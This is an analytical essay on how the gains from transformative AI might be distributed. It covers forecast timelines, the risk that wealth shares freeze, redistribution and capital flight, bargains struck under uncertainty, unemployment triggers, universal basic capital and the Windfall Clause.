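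The signers say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. In the accompanying release, Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

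The most common complaint about the statement was that it proposes no specific policy, so the signatures show wide concern but not agreement on what to do. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, Noah Smith explains that he refused to sign because signing could seem to endorse whatever the organisers proposed next. Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, dismisses the text as a request for research funding that helps keep up excitement about AI. The signers' motives are a fair question, but they have no bearing on whether governments will get enough warning.

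Smith also objects to steering AI development. James Watt couldn't have known whether steam engines would create more jobs than they destroyed, and Smith doubts that today's inventors or officials can do better with AI. Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the text before signing it, replies that companies are already steering AI by pursuing AGI, which he sees as an agenda for displacing workers. Smith's objection is strong against rules about which kinds of AI to build, but much weaker against preparing to support people who lose income, because that doesn't require anyone to predict what an invention will do.

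The economist John Cochrane argued on a Cato Institute podcast that governments can respond to labour market problems if and when they appear, as they dealt with airline safety after people had started flying. He said anyone who wants a rule sooner should first identify a market failure it would fix, since early rules tend to protect established firms. Waiting works if governments get more warning than they need to put a policy in place. Cochrane expects they will, because he thinks productivity will rise slowly and people will adapt, but someone who gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance can't rely on that.

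Critics also argued that acting early has serious downsides. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* cites the European Union's data protection law of 2016, which increased market concentration even though the technologies it covered were well understood. A law about AI's effects in 2030 would rely on much more guesswork. In the rule above, a higher C calls for a higher D, but C depends on the policy. A badly designed licensing system could hold back an industry for decades, while an unused plan for emergency payments mostly wastes the time of the people who wrote it.

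Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, rewrote the statement instead of signing it. His version, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, replaces the passage about steering with a call to build the ability to respond quickly. Building that ability is a form of preparation, and it would make waiting safer by shortening the lead time. One reader doubted that this would work in the United States, where Congress still hasn't dealt with social media's harms to children after more than a decade.

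### What follows from short timelines

Short timelines make distribution urgent if large economic effects follow soon after the capability and the country has a useful policy that it can finish in time. If timelines are very short, there may not be enough time to finish one. In the table of takeoffs, a four-year policy started in 2027 is finished in 2031, two years after the effects arrive in 2029. Short timelines therefore favour measures that governments can put in place quickly, even if slower ones would be better in the long run.

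Few forecasters are certain enough to justify planning for only one date. Ord splits one of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts by US presidential term and gets a 28% chance that TED-AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later or never. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies, because the world would be least prepared for them.

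The other inference is that safety and control should come first, because how people divide the gains matters only if people remain in charge. Forethought's note provides a way to test this by writing expected value as S × V, where S is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the value of the future if one is avoided.

Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover (S) is 80%, and the value of the future without one (V) is 50 on a scale of 100. The expected value is then 40. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.5, and better distribution would have to raise V to about 50.6 to add as much. If S were only 20%, a one-point increase in S would still add 0.5, but distribution would have to raise V to 52.5 to match it. The more likely a takeover is, the stronger the case for working on safety first. Improving distribution still has some value unless a takeover is certain, so the better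 choice depends on how much each kind of work can achieve.

Forethought tentatively concludes that work against takeover has the most effect if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and that work on improving the future in other ways does if it takes longer. This supports a moderate version of "safety first" for anyone with short timelines. But Forethought also identifies extreme concentration of power as the main reason early AI makes the future worse, even without a takeover. The two kinds of work also often need different people. A tax official, for example, can't do much for AI alignment. However, both kinds of work compete for ministers' attention.

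A stronger version of the argument holds that everything except alignment can wait. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it takes over and distribution no longer matters, and if it is aligned, it can help to solve the problem of distribution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems, such as manually searching for new drugs shortly before AI transforms the search, but gives several reasons why it fails for others:

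- People could use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to help everyone else.
- Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, however good the advice.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a winner would have no such reason to share.

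The last reason also applies within countries. People who expect to become very powerful have more reason to resist limits on their power than people who don't yet know whether they will. How much a society could still correct afterwards is a separate question. Aligning AI wouldn't settle it on its own, because somebody would still have to decide whom the AI serves.

### What follows from long timelines

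If large effects are decades away and arrive gradually, ordinary policy may have time to adapt. Governments could watch which jobs disappear, try responses and drop the ones that fail. Forethought expects that by 2035 institutions would have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's, and would be better equipped to adopt the next systems. Rules written now could also be out of date by then. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry, and that double-digit unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. A tax designed around today's leading AI companies might therefore miss most of the profits.

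Even if timelines are long, some work is worth starting now because it takes many years to produce results. Founding a research field or training specialists is more valuable when there is time for the results to matter. A reply to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. In distribution policy, the first claim seems more plausible for a payment system that works in any decade than for an emergency law drafted around one scenario.

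Gradual change may also never produce a single moment that forces a decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This trigger would come early, but AI companies would have to disclose the figure, and it might be a poor guide to wages. A trigger based on the labour share would be more relevant to distribution policy, but much of the warning time would have passed before it moved.

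## Whether distribution can be corrected after a takeoff

A government that isn't ready when AI displaces workers may still be able to correct the distribution of income and wealth later. If so, acting late leads to some years of hardship, and waiting is fairly safe. But if a few owners of AI come to control politics, or can move their wealth where no government can tax it, the damage could last for generations.

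### The case for leaving it until later

The case for delay needs four premises:

1. Society will be much richer, so a small tax will support everybody.
2. People will understand the problem better and may have good advice from AI.
3. Decisions made early could fix mistakes in place.
4. Whoever holds power later will still be able and willing to redistribute.

The size of the payment a small tax can fund depends on growth. Suppose income per person is $90,000 and the government shares out 5% of it equally, so everyone gets $4,500. For the same tax to pay everyone $45,000, income per person has to grow tenfold. That takes about nine years at 30% growth, 47 years at 5% and 116 years at 2%.

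Redistribution through charity would require even more growth. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, imagines American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take 16 years if their wealth doubled annually, but more than 500 years if it grew 2% a year.

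In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, presents the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, which includes the hope for better advice. Voters, politicians and journalists use AI advisers to predict the effects of policies, and trust the advisers enough to support bold policies. Better forecasts would help a society that wants to share but doesn't know how. They would help less when interests conflict, because a rich owner could use the same adviser to find out exactly how much a tax would cost them.

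Russia in the 1990s shows how an early choice can go wrong. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends delaying decisions about who owns space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Keeping options open can itself require early action, such as preventing autocracy after AGI, which the paper also recommends.

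*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends the remaining premise, about power, by arguing that democratic institutions could still correct errors and commit to peaceful redistribution after transformative AI. Most of the arguments against delay are objections to this premise.

### How wealth shares could freeze

People who start with little can catch up today because they can sell their work. Suppose one person has $1 million and another has $10,000. Both earn 5% a year on their savings and reinvest it, and the poorer one also saves $20,000 a year from wages. After 30 years they have about $4.3 million and $1.4 million, so a hundredfold gap has shrunk to threefold. Without the wages, the poorer one has $43,000 and the gap is still hundredfold.

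Laine expects AI to remove this way of catching up. Today, a rich person who wants results has to find talented people and persuade them to help, which is why well-funded companies sometimes lose to poorer rivals. With AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could instead run copies of the best AI researcher or entrepreneur. Money would buy more, and people without it would have little to offer in exchange, so those who had capital at the start would keep their lead.

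The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated machinery, each machine earned less and wages rose. They argue that full automation would end this correction.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to 0.75. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

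Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher than 0.75. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation. Company shares should gain a lot, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is already well above 0.9.

The gaps may also widen after that. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. If large fortunes grew by 20% a year and small ones by 18%, the ratio between them would double every 41 years. Poorer countries have been catching up with richer ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If production no longer depends on workers, a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with.

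In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to contain inequality. The first objection is important because, if customers keep paying more and more for work that only a person can do, wages remain a way to catch up. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't require machines to take every job, but it does require customers to accept a machine-made alternative to nearly everything.

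Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep anything. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who believe company shares will one day buy galaxies lack imagination about superintelligence. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asks why AIs would own nothing and why people would stay in control. These are serious objections to the forecast that today's human hierarchy would become permanent, but they don't support delaying redistribution, because people who had lost control of the world's capital could not redistribute it later.

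*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander's reply to Laine, gives eight reasons why the distribution of wealth might not freeze. In one, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 and investments grow a thousandfold in a year, so somebody who invests half the payment has $25 million a year later. That would create a large gap between savers and spenders, and between people alive now and those born later. It would not help anyone catch up with the very rich. A billionaire who starts with 40,000 times what the saver invests would have $1 trillion a year later, still 40,000 times as much as the saver.

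### Taxing wealth that can move

Alexander thinks democratic governments are pretty likely to tax these fortunes. Voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs might be less willing to tolerate heirs who never die and don't work. If taxes make the fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, the fortunes will shrink as a share of it. If the economy grew 20% a year and taxed fortunes grew 18%, each fortune's share would halve every 41 years.

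Trammell and Patel agree that full automation would remove some familiar objections to redistribution. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and people tend to regard inherited income as less deserved than wages. Redistribution would still be difficult because capital can leave. Investors can build their next factory abroad without moving an existing one.

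Suppose investors hold equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one country raises its tax and investors send all new investment to the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories also wouldn't need a local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

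Today, large countries can threaten a tax haven with sanctions because its economy is small. If factories could expand themselves, the haven that attracted the most capital might outgrow all other countries combined. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would then require more international coordination than it does now, and that this coordination would be harder to achieve. They have only a tenuous hope that AI will help countries monitor one another and keep their promises.

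A tax on what people consume should be harder to escape, because people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. If the government charged everyone the same rate and shared the revenue equally, the tax wouldn't discourage saving either. But Trammell and Patel say it would still allow ownership to become completely concentrated in the long run. A late reform might therefore help people's incomes a good deal without doing much to change who controls the machines.

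### Political power without economic leverage

Voters can secure redistribution only while their votes still affect what the government does. Laine argues that for two centuries, states have had selfish reasons to treat their people well. An educated and fairly free population made a country richer and stronger, and workers or soldiers who refused to cooperate could bring it to a halt. Once machines run the factories and the army, a state loses nothing by neglecting its people, and it might even gain an edge over rivals that spend more on theirs.

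*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes how this leverage may have helped produce democracy. Industrial work brought people into cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read. Both changes made it easier for them to organise strikes if elites denied them political representation. If democracy depended on those conditions, it may not survive without them.

They reply that this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value highly, mainly the elderly, but also disabled and destitute people. Such arrangements can sustain themselves. A rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and those taxpayers keep paying partly because they would face the same penalty.

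This shows that a group can keep its income without being economically useful. It is weaker evidence about a society in which almost nobody is useful, because pensioners share a country with workers who expect to grow old themselves and who still have the leverage that Laine describes. No developed country has yet tried to support most of its people after their labour lost its economic value.

Norway comes closest to a hopeful precedent, and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and more static version of Norway, with AI in place of oil. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests it may be safer to secure democratic control before the windfall than to count on establishing it afterwards.

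Another reply, from Trammell and Patel, is that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. New technology may spread destructive power widely, and they think a society could, with some imagination, give everyone enough leverage to demand a say without letting anyone cause a catastrophe. One reader objected that biological weapons mostly threaten people, so a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to see a large, free population as a danger. The objection is convincing, and ordinary institutions look like a better way to secure people's say than mutual threats.

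Alexander suggests a modest early step. Developers write documents that specify how their AI should behave, and these could state whom it obeys when instructions conflict. A government could ask companies to change "listen to your parent company" to "listen to the US government". This could determine whether elected officials could still introduce taxes or dividends, but it protects voters only if the government stays democratic.

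### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning until the lightning strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to AI, and gives a simple example with two parties, A and B. It is equally likely that A will end up with 100 units of resources and B with 25, or the reverse. Both are risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. A square root captures this:

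utility = √resources

Without a deal, each party's expected utility is

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √25 = 7.5

If they agree to split the total of 125 equally, each is certain to get 62.5, and

√62.5 ≈ 7.91

Each party would have accepted a guaranteed 56.25 units instead of the gamble, since the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. The deal is therefore worth about six units to each of them, though it creates no new resources. After they learn the result, an equal split would require the winner to give up 37.5 units.

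For great powers the stakes are larger. In Forethought's second example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources. At even odds, each side's gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split gives each of them 5,000. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the surplus from a deal, or what remains after both sides have received just enough to accept it, is

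10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as each had at least about an 8% chance of winning. Waiting for information reduces the surplus on average. For example, if the odds are even now and a year of progress will give one side a 90% chance of winning, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60%, whichever side it is.

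Individuals could make similar deals if they differ in how much risk they will accept. Bob, who is cautious, and Annie, who is indifferent to risk, will each have 100 units in a rich future and 10 in a poor one, and the two futures are equally likely. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but his prospects are now worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6 without the deal.

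People who fear losing their wages could in principle insure themselves this way with people who expect AI to make them rich, but courts in most common-law countries won't generally enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. So private deals would mostly have to use wealth that people already own, which excludes those who need the insurance most. A law that taxes future gains to cover future losses could include them.

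Because people may misjudge such deals, Forethought proposes several safeguards. People would have to show that they understand a deal before entering it. Nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A court or an agreed AI model could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. Treaties could also cover a limited period, like the Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, though each side might then race to be stronger before the next negotiation.

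The most obvious problem is that the winner may break the deal. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, pointed out that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers, but it is unsure whether either approach would work.

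How unreliable a deal can be and still be worth making depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose that an equal split between the two powers has a 50% chance of holding. If failure only returns them to the original race, the deal is worth as much to each side as about 700 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for no deal. But if it fails because one side secretly pulls ahead, the side that kept its promise gets 1 unit. The deal is then worth only about 71 guaranteed units to that side, less than racing, so an agreement that nobody can verify may be worse than no agreement.

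An enforceable treaty that includes a dictatorship could guarantee that country's rulers a vast share of the future, along with power over people who never consented.

### Ending poverty without ending inequality

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course of action in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Output still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Every citizen receives a dividend, which *Introducing Plan A* puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

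Nobody in that America is poor by present standards. The dispute is about the epilogue, in which people receive claims on resources in space and may sell them, so the distribution of wealth before AGI affects who ends up owning those resources. Critics object that this treats a permanent underclass as acceptable as long as its members are rich. The project kept the epilogue out of the main text because it worried that officials in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange.

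Alexander has little sympathy with this worry. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes rule by a few oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between human extinction and plenty for all. Even then, charity might make everyone very rich. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. If he came to own galaxies, the essay's worst case is that an ordinary person would own a moon in one of them.

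The critics reply that vast wealth might buy longer lives as well as bigger houses. If people can live for as long as they can pay for the energy and computing power that sustain them, someone with a thousand times the resources might live a thousand times as long. The critics also expect the prospect of a permanent hierarchy to encourage recklessness now, because anyone who thinks the distribution of wealth will soon become fixed has a reason to acquire as much as possible first and to oppose safety measures that cause delay.

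They suggest banning the sale of space claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs, or allocating most of space much later. A ban on sales would have prevented the Russian voucher disaster, but it would also block some trades that benefit both sides. The epilogue's own supporting material discusses releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium.

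The case for delay is much stronger for poverty than for inequality. In a rich enough world, a small tax or a few generous donors could end poverty at any time. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on donors, though, and donors could stop cooperating after a shock or a new bargain among themselves. Growth doesn't close a relative gap, because it multiplies both sides. Closing the gap means taking assets from the people with the most power to resist, and their share may be larger by the time anyone tries.

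### The difference that speed makes

Redistribution would be cheap only if growth were explosive, as the arithmetic of the 5% tax shows. The most extreme version of capital flight also depends on explosive growth, because investors could move most of their capital within a year only if returns were very high. Neither would happen in an economy growing at 5% a year. Useful AI advice requires capable AI but not a fast takeoff, and a slow takeoff would give voters more time to learn which advisers to trust.

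The distribution of wealth freezes once machines can replace workers almost everywhere, however quickly that happens and whether it happens in 2035 or 2135. Trammell and Patel make no claim about the date. Speed does affect who owns what when the freeze begins. Someone who invests $5,000 of wages a year at 5% has about $165,000 after 20 years, but only about $10,000 after two.

Workers would also lose political leverage more gradually in a slow takeoff. If they recognised the loss in time, they could use their remaining power to win lasting rights while employers still needed them. The time available for early bargains depends on how long it stays uncertain who will win. A fast takeoff could settle that within months, but even in a slow one, the opportunity would end once a clear winner emerged.

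## Distribution policies that can be prepared before the date is known

A government can prepare for AI to displace workers without knowing when it will happen. Some preparations are useful even if AI changes little, some can be enacted in advance and take effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold, and some make sense only if most labour loses its value.

| When the policy is worth having | Examples | What to do now |
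|---|---|---|
| Whatever happens | Faster benefit payments, better data on AI use, easier entry to licensed occupations | Carry it out |
| If many people lose jobs | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out | Pass it with a trigger |
| If most labour loses its value | A basic income large enough to live on, very high taxes on capital | Design it, test it and perhaps start acquiring assets |

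Anthropic (2026), in its June framework for US economic policy, similarly sets out three tiers of response, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks. Its recommendation to replace the old computer systems that many US states use for unemployment insurance may be the best value, since new systems would help in any recession. During the pandemic, the old ones took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

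Investment accounts for every citizen would matter most if wages collapsed, but Anthropic puts them in the lowest tier because they need time to grow. At a 7% return, $5,000 becomes about $19,300 in 20 years but only $7,000 in five. Small accounts therefore suit long timelines, and if timelines are short the government would have to put in far more at the start.

Some measures could also do harm if the government misjudges what kind of shock it faces. A tax credit for firms that keep and retrain staff can save jobs in a short slump, but if demand for those jobs never returns, the credit pays firms to delay layoffs and ties people's income more tightly to employment.

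### How a trigger would work

A trigger needs an indicator, a threshold, an automatic consequence and a rule for switching it off. The United States has had one since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic says that the programme can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* recommends support that expands automatically when disruption passes set thresholds.

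Suppose a law extends unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 once the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 6%, and ends the extension when the average has stayed below 5.5% for six months. The unemployment rate starts at 4.5% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each month.

| Month | Unemployment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0% | Unemployment reaches the threshold |
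| 7 | 6.25% | The three-month average reaches it |
| 8 | 6.5% | The government publishes the figure, and the extension becomes law |
| 9 | 6.75% | A modern payment system starts paying |
| 14 | 8.0% | A system that needs six months to adapt starts paying |

Somebody who lost their job at the beginning runs out of benefits in month 6, so even the modern system leaves them without payments for three months, and the old system for eight. Using the latest monthly figure instead of an average would start payments only one month sooner, and a single odd reading could then set off the trigger. A threshold of 5% would start payments in month 5, before anyone's benefits ran out, but it would also start them more often.

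US unemployment rose above 6% in 2003, 2008 and 2020, and AI caused none of those increases. Extending unemployment benefits would still have made sense each time, since people without work need money whatever the cause, but introducing a permanent basic income would have been an expensive mistake. A permanent policy should therefore require a second indicator besides unemployment, or begin as a one-year payment that lapses unless the legislature renews it.

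An unemployment trigger can also miss a large change in who receives income. This table applies Anthropic's tiers to two of the 2030 scenarios that Korinek and colleagues modelled.

| Scenario | Unemployment | Labour share (60% without AI) | Tier reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 4.6% | 56.1% | Lowest |
| Extreme | 11.9% | 45.2% | Middle |

In the extreme scenario, office workers and professionals together lose 31% of their pay, but unemployment stays below its pandemic peak of nearly 15%. The policies Anthropic reserves for the highest tier, including new taxes and large-scale redistribution, would therefore not start. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and the labour share, but gives no thresholds for them.

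A trigger set at three percentage points below the labour share's usual level would activate in both scenarios. However, the figures are quarterly, and statisticians revise them. The share can also fall because profits have surged, even if nobody has lost work. Such a false alarm matters less if the trigger raises a tax on profits, because the extra profits exist to be taxed.

AI companies' revenue should move earlier than either measure. For the same reason, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) recommends tracking research breakthroughs, new products, financial markets and the use of AI across the economy. But revenue doesn't show whether anyone has lost wages, and a company might book its AI sales under another product to stay below a threshold. Revenue is therefore better for deciding when a government starts setting money aside than when it starts paying people.

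### Who controls the assets

A government that decides to share income from AI also has to choose whether to share the assets. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens, from least to most.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Donors |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash | Private owners, whom elected governments tax and regulate |
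| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling | Citizens, as shareholders |
| UBC with kill switches | Equipment that each owner can shut down | Citizens, directly |

Universal basic services give people free housing, food and the like instead of cash, and a government could pay for them from taxes or from a fund. Alaska's wealth fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

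Owning shares in an AI company matters most when the company can move its operations abroad. If it moves its data centres, a government that funds a basic income by taxing them loses the revenue, but a wealth fund or a citizen with shares in the company still receives dividends.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is approximate. A wealth fund with 30% of a company could force it to change course, whereas millions of small shareholders might never agree on what the company should do. But a government that no longer answered to voters would control the fund and could stop the payments.

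A simpler alternative is to give people cash and let them buy shares if they want. Somebody who needs the money for medical bills could then spend it on those. Trammell and Ho answer that people may save too little, that a large public fund can invest more cheaply and reach private companies, and that concentrated ownership harms everyone. The last reason is the most persuasive, because it applies even if everybody is sensible. One person's sale barely affects how concentrated ownership is, so millions of people could each make a reasonable decision to sell and together lose their influence.

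### Why the effective policy changes as AI improves

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these schemes in a model where output requires both machines and thinking:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including chips and robots. H is human cognitive work, AI is the work of AI software, and G combines the two into a total amount of thinking, S. Machines can't replace thinking in this model, and thinking can't replace machines, so whichever is scarcer receives most of the income. In a simple case with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5,

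physical capital's share of income = S / (S + K)

When S and K are equal, the share is 50%. If AI makes thinking ten times as plentiful and the stock of machines stays the same, the share rises to 91%.

| Stage | What holds back output | Where income goes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool | Human thinking | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | People doing the other tasks | Workers and owners of physical capital, after a longer period of high AI profits |
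| AI can do every essential task | Chips, robots and other machines | Almost entirely owners of physical capital |

AI software's share tends towards zero at every stage, because companies can copy software onto any suitable chip but have to build each chip. A tax on the use of AI models (often called a token tax, after the units of text they process) could reduce inequality in the early years, when AI profits may rise sharply, but would therefore eventually become irrelevant.

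During the first two stages, wages still spread income widely because everyone has one brain to earn with. At the last stage, the distribution of physical capital determines the distribution of income. Universal basic capital (UBC) changes who owns that capital, while a capital tax that pays for a basic income only shares the proceeds. Under the tax, the owners keep the means and the motive to lobby against it.

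They could, for example, lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than profits. A basic income of $12,000 is 13% of an average income of $90,000. If the economy grew 10% a year and the payment stayed fixed, it would fall to 5% of average income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to capital income. UBC adjusts automatically, but they say people must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, because ownership would then become concentrated again.

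They also consider permits that companies would have to buy before building robots or computing capacity, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Sharing out the permit revenue would work much like funding a basic income with a capital tax, but companies would find the permits harder to evade because they pay before they build.

The model supports spreading capital income, but it contains no estimate of how soon each stage would come, and it leaves out market power. If a single company owned the only AI good enough for some essential work, the company could charge far more than the AI cost to run. Software's share and the revenue from a token tax might then stay high for years. If Growiec and colleagues are right, however, a public fund that held only AI developers' shares might own the wrong assets. It would also need to invest in chipmakers, data centres and robots.

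### Replacing taxes on wages

Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so their revenue tends to lag behind output when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose the tax rates are 30% on labour and 15% on capital. With labour income of 60 and capital income of 40,

revenue = 0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24

In the extreme scenario for 2030, labour receives 59.8 and capital 72.6, so

revenue = 0.30 × 59.8 + 0.15 × 72.6 ≈ 28.8

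The government collects 20% more revenue, but the economy has grown by 32% and many more people need support. If AI displaced workers without raising output much, revenue would fall.

A consumption tax could fill much of the gap for a while. Growiec and colleagues cite a finding by Korinek and Lockwood that it could play the main role while the labour share is falling. But it takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn, unless the government makes it progressive or returns the money to them. It would also raise less if an automated economy used most of its output to build more machines. A 20% tax raises 16% of output when people consume 80% of it, but only 6% when they consume 30%.

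Land can't move abroad, and electricity meters already record energy use, so taxes on either would be relatively easy to collect. But the tax base would be small at first, because less than 5% of income goes to natural resources. Higher capital taxes would reach the income that is growing, but capital can move abroad.

### A promise made early and paid later

AI companies could also commit to sharing very large profits before they earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The share donated depends on the company's profits as a percentage of world output. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

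| Profits as a share of world output | Share donated | Donation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would donate $488 billion, about a tenth of its profits. For a company with a 1% chance of ever earning profits that large, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at only $649 million in present value. They argue that this low expected cost makes the promise legal for a US company, because courts judge a donation by what it seemed likely to cost when the managers agreed to it. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest then and later yielded over $5 billion.

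By the same reasoning, the promise gets more expensive as success becomes more likely. With a 20% chance of success, the expected cost would be about $13 billion even if nothing else changed, and shareholders would have more reason to object.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But the clause needs only a company's agreement, whereas a tax needs a political majority. Money from the clause can also go to people in other countries.

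The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause pays out only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. By then, the company might be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise. Governments might also intervene before the clause pays out, as the United States did when it broke up the Bell telephone company, whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4% of world output. The essay understates the donation, though this doesn't affect its objection about power. It says that a company with profits of 10% of world output would donate 1.81% of those profits, but the schedule gives 1.81% of *world output*, which is 18% of the profits.

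The Collective Intelligence Project would rather spread the opportunity to benefit from AI in advance, which it calls predistribution. Its suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, open-source models, better internet access, and AI that helps workers do new things. Skills and access help people earn a living while AI is a tool, but if AI could do every job, only owning assets would still provide an income.

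### What governments and companies have proposed

Governments had enacted very little of this by late 2026, and the more ambitious ideas for AI were still proposals. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% return, that deposit would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. President Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts federal stakes in more than a dozen companies.

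| Proposal | Public stake | How the public would get it |
|---|---|---|
| White House discussions | Undecided | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2026 | 5% of each leading AI company | Companies would give shares to US public funds |
| Altman, separately | 2.5% of large companies' value each year | A tax paid in shares |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies | A compulsory one-time transfer |

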